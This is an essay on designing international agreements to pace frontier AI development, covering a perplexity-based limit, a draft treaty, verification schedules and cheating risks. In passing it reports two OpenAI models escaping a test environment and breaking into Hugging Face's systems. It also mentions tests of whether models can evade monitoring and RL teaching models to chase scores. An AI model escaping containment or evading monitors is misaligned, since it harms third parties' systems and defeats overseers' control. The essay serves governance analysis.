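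China was among the states open to a new protocol, but a paper it submitted in 2022 defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, by features such as being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would change little. A group of willing states could write a stronger treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty.

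## Drafting a conditional slowdown of AI development

On 28 July 2026, AI developers issued a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that asked for tools to pace their own work. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

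Each developer might promise to slow down if the others do. Several people have proposed terms for such a promise, but most of the proposals lack a certifier, a deadline or a penalty.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's objection

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first test would be whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

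OpenAI suggested using perplexity to decide when a developer has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures on 22 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the logarithm reached about 0.76.

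Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that this measure alone would not contain the risks. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The second stage can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. The table uses figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and adds an invented limit of 0.89.

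| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on a combined capability index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Banned |

The limit would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

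Pachocki had acknowledged that better reasoning does not show up in perplexity and that developers use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out larger gaps in the proposal, which does not specify where the first limit lies, who would verify it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

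Amodei's proposal relies less on agreement among companies. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he outlined a law under which officials could block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way. But Amodei regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

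### Company promises that depend on rivals

Some company safety policies already contain conditional commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company first had to confirm that the risks had changed, and it had to announce the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 contained a similar exception that applied if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

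A clause that lets an AI company relax its safeguards if a rival does something reckless works like a condition subsequent, since the company's duty to keep the safeguards lasts until that happens. Such clauses are understandable, because a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over how others build AI. But the company that would benefit from relaxing its safeguards also decides whether its rival has been reckless enough to justify doing so. If two companies have such clauses, each can cite the other's relaxation as grounds for its own.

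Companies also judge for themselves how dangerous their models are. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the level of risk it calls "critical". In July it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

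Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company would publish its own assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A better clause would let an outside evaluator decide whether the threshold has been crossed, and set a date after which it counts as crossed unless the evaluator has found otherwise.

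### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither government has embraced a slowdown. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Trump administration has since encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Altman said in July 2026 that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), but that discussion does not commit anyone to slow down.

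China's published plans also favour speed. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Because these targets are for using AI, a cap on training the largest models would not necessarily prevent China from meeting them. That gives negotiators a little room to propose such a cap.

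### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for governments comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

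| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above $10^{24}$ operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above $10^{23}$ |
| Training above $10^{22}$ operations but within those bans | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s only at a declared, monitored site |
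| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Restricted or banned |

Parties would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and bring them into monitored buildings. The training ban has no such grace period, so it would apply for up to four months before inspectors had a complete register to check. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. Washington or Beijing seems very unlikely to do that just after deciding that the treaty threatened its supreme interests.

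Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, so they sketch six stages. These start with a joint declaration and a hotline, move on to data exchanges and advance notice of large training runs, and only later include binding limits. This order makes sense because each stage would test the methods the next one needs. But the stages have no deadlines, and neither side would lose anything specific by stopping after the second.

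### Who acts first when one side leads

The side that disarms first under an agreement may lose its means of defence. An AI developer that pauses keeps its chips and can resume within days, but it can't recover the lost time. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Suppose A leads B by nine months. If each side has to stop where it is, B stays nine months behind for as long as the agreement lasts and has little reason to sign. If both accept a common ceiling at A's present level, B can keep working until it reaches the ceiling, and it catches up after nine months. A ceiling that lasts only three months is easier for both to accept, because it reduces A's lead by at most three months and still lets B keep working.

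The sides can act simultaneously instead of taking turns. They can hand in their chip registers on the same day, admit inspectors in the same week and start a cap at the same hour. Before handing in its register, each side could give the certifier a digital fingerprint of it, so neither could change its figures undetected after seeing the other's.

B may still want something in return for opening its data centres. Under MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so China could buy chips now blocked by American export controls, as long as inspectors tracked them. Amodei wants to keep restricting those sales, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An American negotiator would probably have to offer some chips or another concession that Beijing values as much.

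American companies have already taken small first steps. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models to improve safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps were reversible, so they suited a company moving first. But neither company said it would continue its pause only if a rival took a matching step, so the pauses put no particular pressure on anyone else.

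### Who is bound

Governments have to sign, because only they can bind every company on their territory. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) covers this risk. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A government should guarantee the conduct of its AI companies outright instead of promising to use its influence, because it can send the police to a data centre or cut off the power. Lebanon does not have comparable control over Hezbollah.

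Rented chips need a separate rule. A Chinese company might train a model in Malaysia on American chips that belong to a Singaporean firm. Each of the four governments could then say that another was responsible. The text can make two of them answer:

> Each party is responsible for all AI training on its territory, whoever owns the chips, and for training abroad that a company based on its territory orders, pays for or controls. No party shall let its companies rent AI chips in a state that denies the commission entry.

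If Malaysia and China have both signed, inspectors can get records from the data centre and from the customer. If Malaysia hasn't signed, the last sentence still binds China. A company could use a foreign shell firm to conceal its role, so the commission would also need to see who pays the bill. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which adds an incentive to join.

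No treaty can bind everyone who has downloaded a model. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and try only to limit further training. But by their estimate, 16 H100s can perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, so they would reach the $10^{23}$ limit on further training in about 73 days. A cluster of that size is just small enough to stay outside the monitored sites, so someone could use one to break the limit without any inspector noticing.

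Publishers are easier to bind. A party can forbid its companies to release the weights of any new model trained above the cap. That ban has to apply from the first day, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic, which has warned about the misuse of open-weight models, said in the summer that it had never advocated banning them, so a wider ban would have little support even among cautious developers.

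### Who certifies

A serious flaw in MIRI's draft is that an accused government could block an inspection that might clear it, but not a military strike. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Their draft also lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and the Council reviews these only afterwards.

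Outside assessors have started work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

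These assessors can learn things that satellites and network taps can't reveal, such as whether staff are splitting one training run into several to stay under a cap. They could give useful evidence to an international certifier but would be a poor substitute for one. American companies chose them and set the terms of their access, so Beijing has little reason to rely on their word. They also don't cover secret government projects.

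Redactions could also cause the kind of trouble that vague reports on IRA weapons caused in Northern Ireland. METR's earlier report on Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded scheme, was published with much of its evidence removed. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining what was speeding up the research would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to hide a method, but it wouldn't justify hiding whether a developer had kept its promise. The contract should list findings that the company may never redact, starting with a yes or no on whether it exceeded the cap.

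### An illustrative four-step schedule

The following hypothetical schedule is for two states, A and B, with A ahead in AI development. A five-member commission needs three votes to reach a decision. A and B appoint one member each, and the other three come from countries that both accept, so neither state can block a finding alone. The agreement enters into force on Day 1.

| Step | Evidence | Deadline | Certifier | Deposit from each side | Default |
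|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare all AI chips | Registers, sales and customs records | Day 120 | Commission | $5 billion in a neutral bank, held until the agreement ends | If one register is missing, the commission returns the other unopened |
| 2. Admit inspectors | Random chip counts, working cameras and network taps | Day 180 | Commission, on its inspectors' report | The same money | The commission presumes against a side that refuses access, and step 3 waits |
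| 3. Cap training at $10^{25}$ operations, and keep new models from helping to build their successors for 60 days | Repeated samples of computations, power readings, staff interviews, embedded assessors | Days 181–270 | Commission | Also 2% of registered chips, switched off in a third country | If the commission has not reported by day 270, the cap continues for 30 days and then ends |
| 4. Extend the cap by 180 days and include other states with many chips | A clean report on step 3, and the new members' registers | Day 271, or day 301 if the report is late | Commission | The same money and chips, returned 180 days after the cap ends | Without a clean report, both sides are free of the cap but inspectors stay for 180 days |

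Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that many took far less. A cap at $10^{26}$ would therefore hardly have slowed Anthropic down, though it might have sounded strict two years earlier. The third step of the illustration sets the cap at $10^{25}$ instead. It counts every stage of training, including generating answers with one model to train another, because developers would otherwise move their work to whichever stage the cap left out.

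Two rich governments may not care much about $5 billion, so the later deposit consists of chips. A side with a million registered chips puts 20,000 out of use and can't easily get them back. The commission destroys forfeited chips, because giving them to the other side would reward false accusations. No deposit could outweigh what a government might expect to gain from building superintelligence first. The deposit can discourage smaller breaches, but stopping a serious attempt requires detecting it within the breakout time.

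The defaults are meant to give neither party much reason to delay the report. A, the leader, might want the cap to end, and B might want it to last until B has caught up. A would therefore have a reason to obstruct the report if the cap ended at once without one, and B would have a reason if the cap then continued indefinitely. Thirty extra days are too few to help or hurt either party much.

### One disputed breach, day by day

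Suppose that five weeks after the cap begins, A suspects a secret data centre in B. The days below count from A's complaint.

| Day | What happens | What follows under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives the commission infrared images of a textile mill and invoices for chip-cooling equipment. The mill is not on B's register. | The cap continues for both sides. A puts up a deposit that it will lose if the complaint is unfounded. |
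| 2 | B answers that a private company mines cryptocurrency there. | The commission votes four to one to inspect. |
| 3 | B opens four of the mill's five halls. The mill draws 10 megawatts, but those halls use only three. | Seven megawatts could run about 5,000 AI chips. B must switch off 5,000 of its declared chips until it opens the fifth hall. |
| 5 | B opens the hall. Inspectors find 5,000 unregistered chips. | B has broken step 1, whoever owns the chips. |
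| 6–9 | A alleges a training run above the cap. The company says it only answered customers' questions. Inspectors find a half-trained model, and electricity bills that show 14 days of use. | In 14 days these chips could have performed about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a quarter of the cap. |
| 10 | The commission finds the register breach "proved" and the alleged breach of the cap "unfounded". | B forfeits its $5 billion and must post a new deposit. The chips go to a monitored site, the commission orders more inspections, and A gets its complaint deposit back. |

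The electricity bills are stronger evidence than the company's own logs, because the power supply limits how much the chips could have computed even if the company had deleted its records. The two findings keep the agreement in force. A was right to be suspicious but wrong about the cap, so it has no grounds to start a giant training run. B has lost money and a secret site. If A had been free to decide alone, it could have treated the fifth hall as proof of all its suspicions.

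The procedure would be too slow for a larger cluster. A hidden group of 100,000 such chips could reach the cap in about three days, before inspectors entered the last hall. MIRI's draft is no faster, because it gives the accused five days to explain itself and another 24 hours to admit inspectors, even if the Executive Council approves the inspection immediately. The schedule therefore depends on finding very large sites during the first 180 days, before the cap starts.

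### Secret work

Critics of any slowdown can object that one side will continue in secret while the other complies. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. At the rate used above, 1,000 chips would take 289 days to reach the cap, which is longer than the cap's first term. But 5,000 chips would take only 58 days, so a side with a few thousand hidden chips might succeed in cheating.

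The best reply is that a cheat would not gain much at first. A model just above the cap would resemble existing models, and the cheat would risk its deposit and the rest of the agreement to build it. To get well ahead, the cheat would need either a site large enough for others to find or a long time, during which somebody might reveal the project. The objection is therefore weak against a three-month cap and much stronger against a ten-year halt, during which a hidden cluster could keep growing while its algorithms improved.

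### Progress without more chips

A cap on computing also doesn't stop methods from improving. If algorithms keep improving by a factor of three each year, a cap of $10^{25}$ would have to fall to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after a year to block equally capable models. If AI doubled that pace, the cap would have to fall to about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. A single invention could also upset any schedule for lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years of ordinary progress at once.

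Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for inspectors to interview. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and takes part in more than 90 per cent of it. A government could dismiss most of its researchers and let models continue their work on declared chips that appeared to be serving customers. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that once AI can do much of its own development, controls would have to cover the use of models as well as their training.

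The 60-day wait in step 3 addresses part of this objection, because embedded assessors can check whether a company has given a new model access to its research systems. But older models are already improving research and could continue to do so. The objection therefore still partly holds, and it is the best reason to keep each cap short and make its renewal depend on new tests of what models can do.

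### What the leader gives up

An American critic could object that a common ceiling gives China time to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. The loss under the illustrative schedule is smaller, but ninety days is still a quarter of a twelve-month lead or half of a six-month one, and the 180-day extension could use up the rest.

America's lead over China may be too short for the safety work its defenders want to use it for. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks the United States is rarely more than a year ahead. By these estimates, if America slowed down that much alone, it would probably lose its whole lead before finishing the safety work. It could keep the lead for that long only if China slowed down as well. Protecting the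 lead is still an objection for anyone who thinks the safety work needs just a few months, or who fears a Chinese lead more than an accident, but for anyone who shares both of Amodei's estimates, it is a reason to include China in the agreement.

### Help for spies

Inspectors could learn how a rival trains its models and where it keeps its chips. Technical methods can partly address the first risk, since a certifier can check fingerprints and repeated computations without removing the model from its site, but nobody has yet tested the whole procedure between hostile states. A party could also exclude its newest methods from the samples for a few months, but this would weaken the evidence about the runs that worry its rival most.

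Locations are harder to protect. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. A register would reveal much more about smaller and military sites, and this information is especially dangerous under MIRI's draft, which requires chips to be gathered into fewer places, partly so that other states can disable them more easily, and authorises attacks on them under some conditions. A defence ministry could reasonably refuse to give a rival that register. The parties could leave out the clause on attacks and let only the neutral members of the commission see the addresses of military sites. But the parties' intelligence agencies would still try to obtain the addresses, so a government could still object to registering any site it is not prepared to see bombed.
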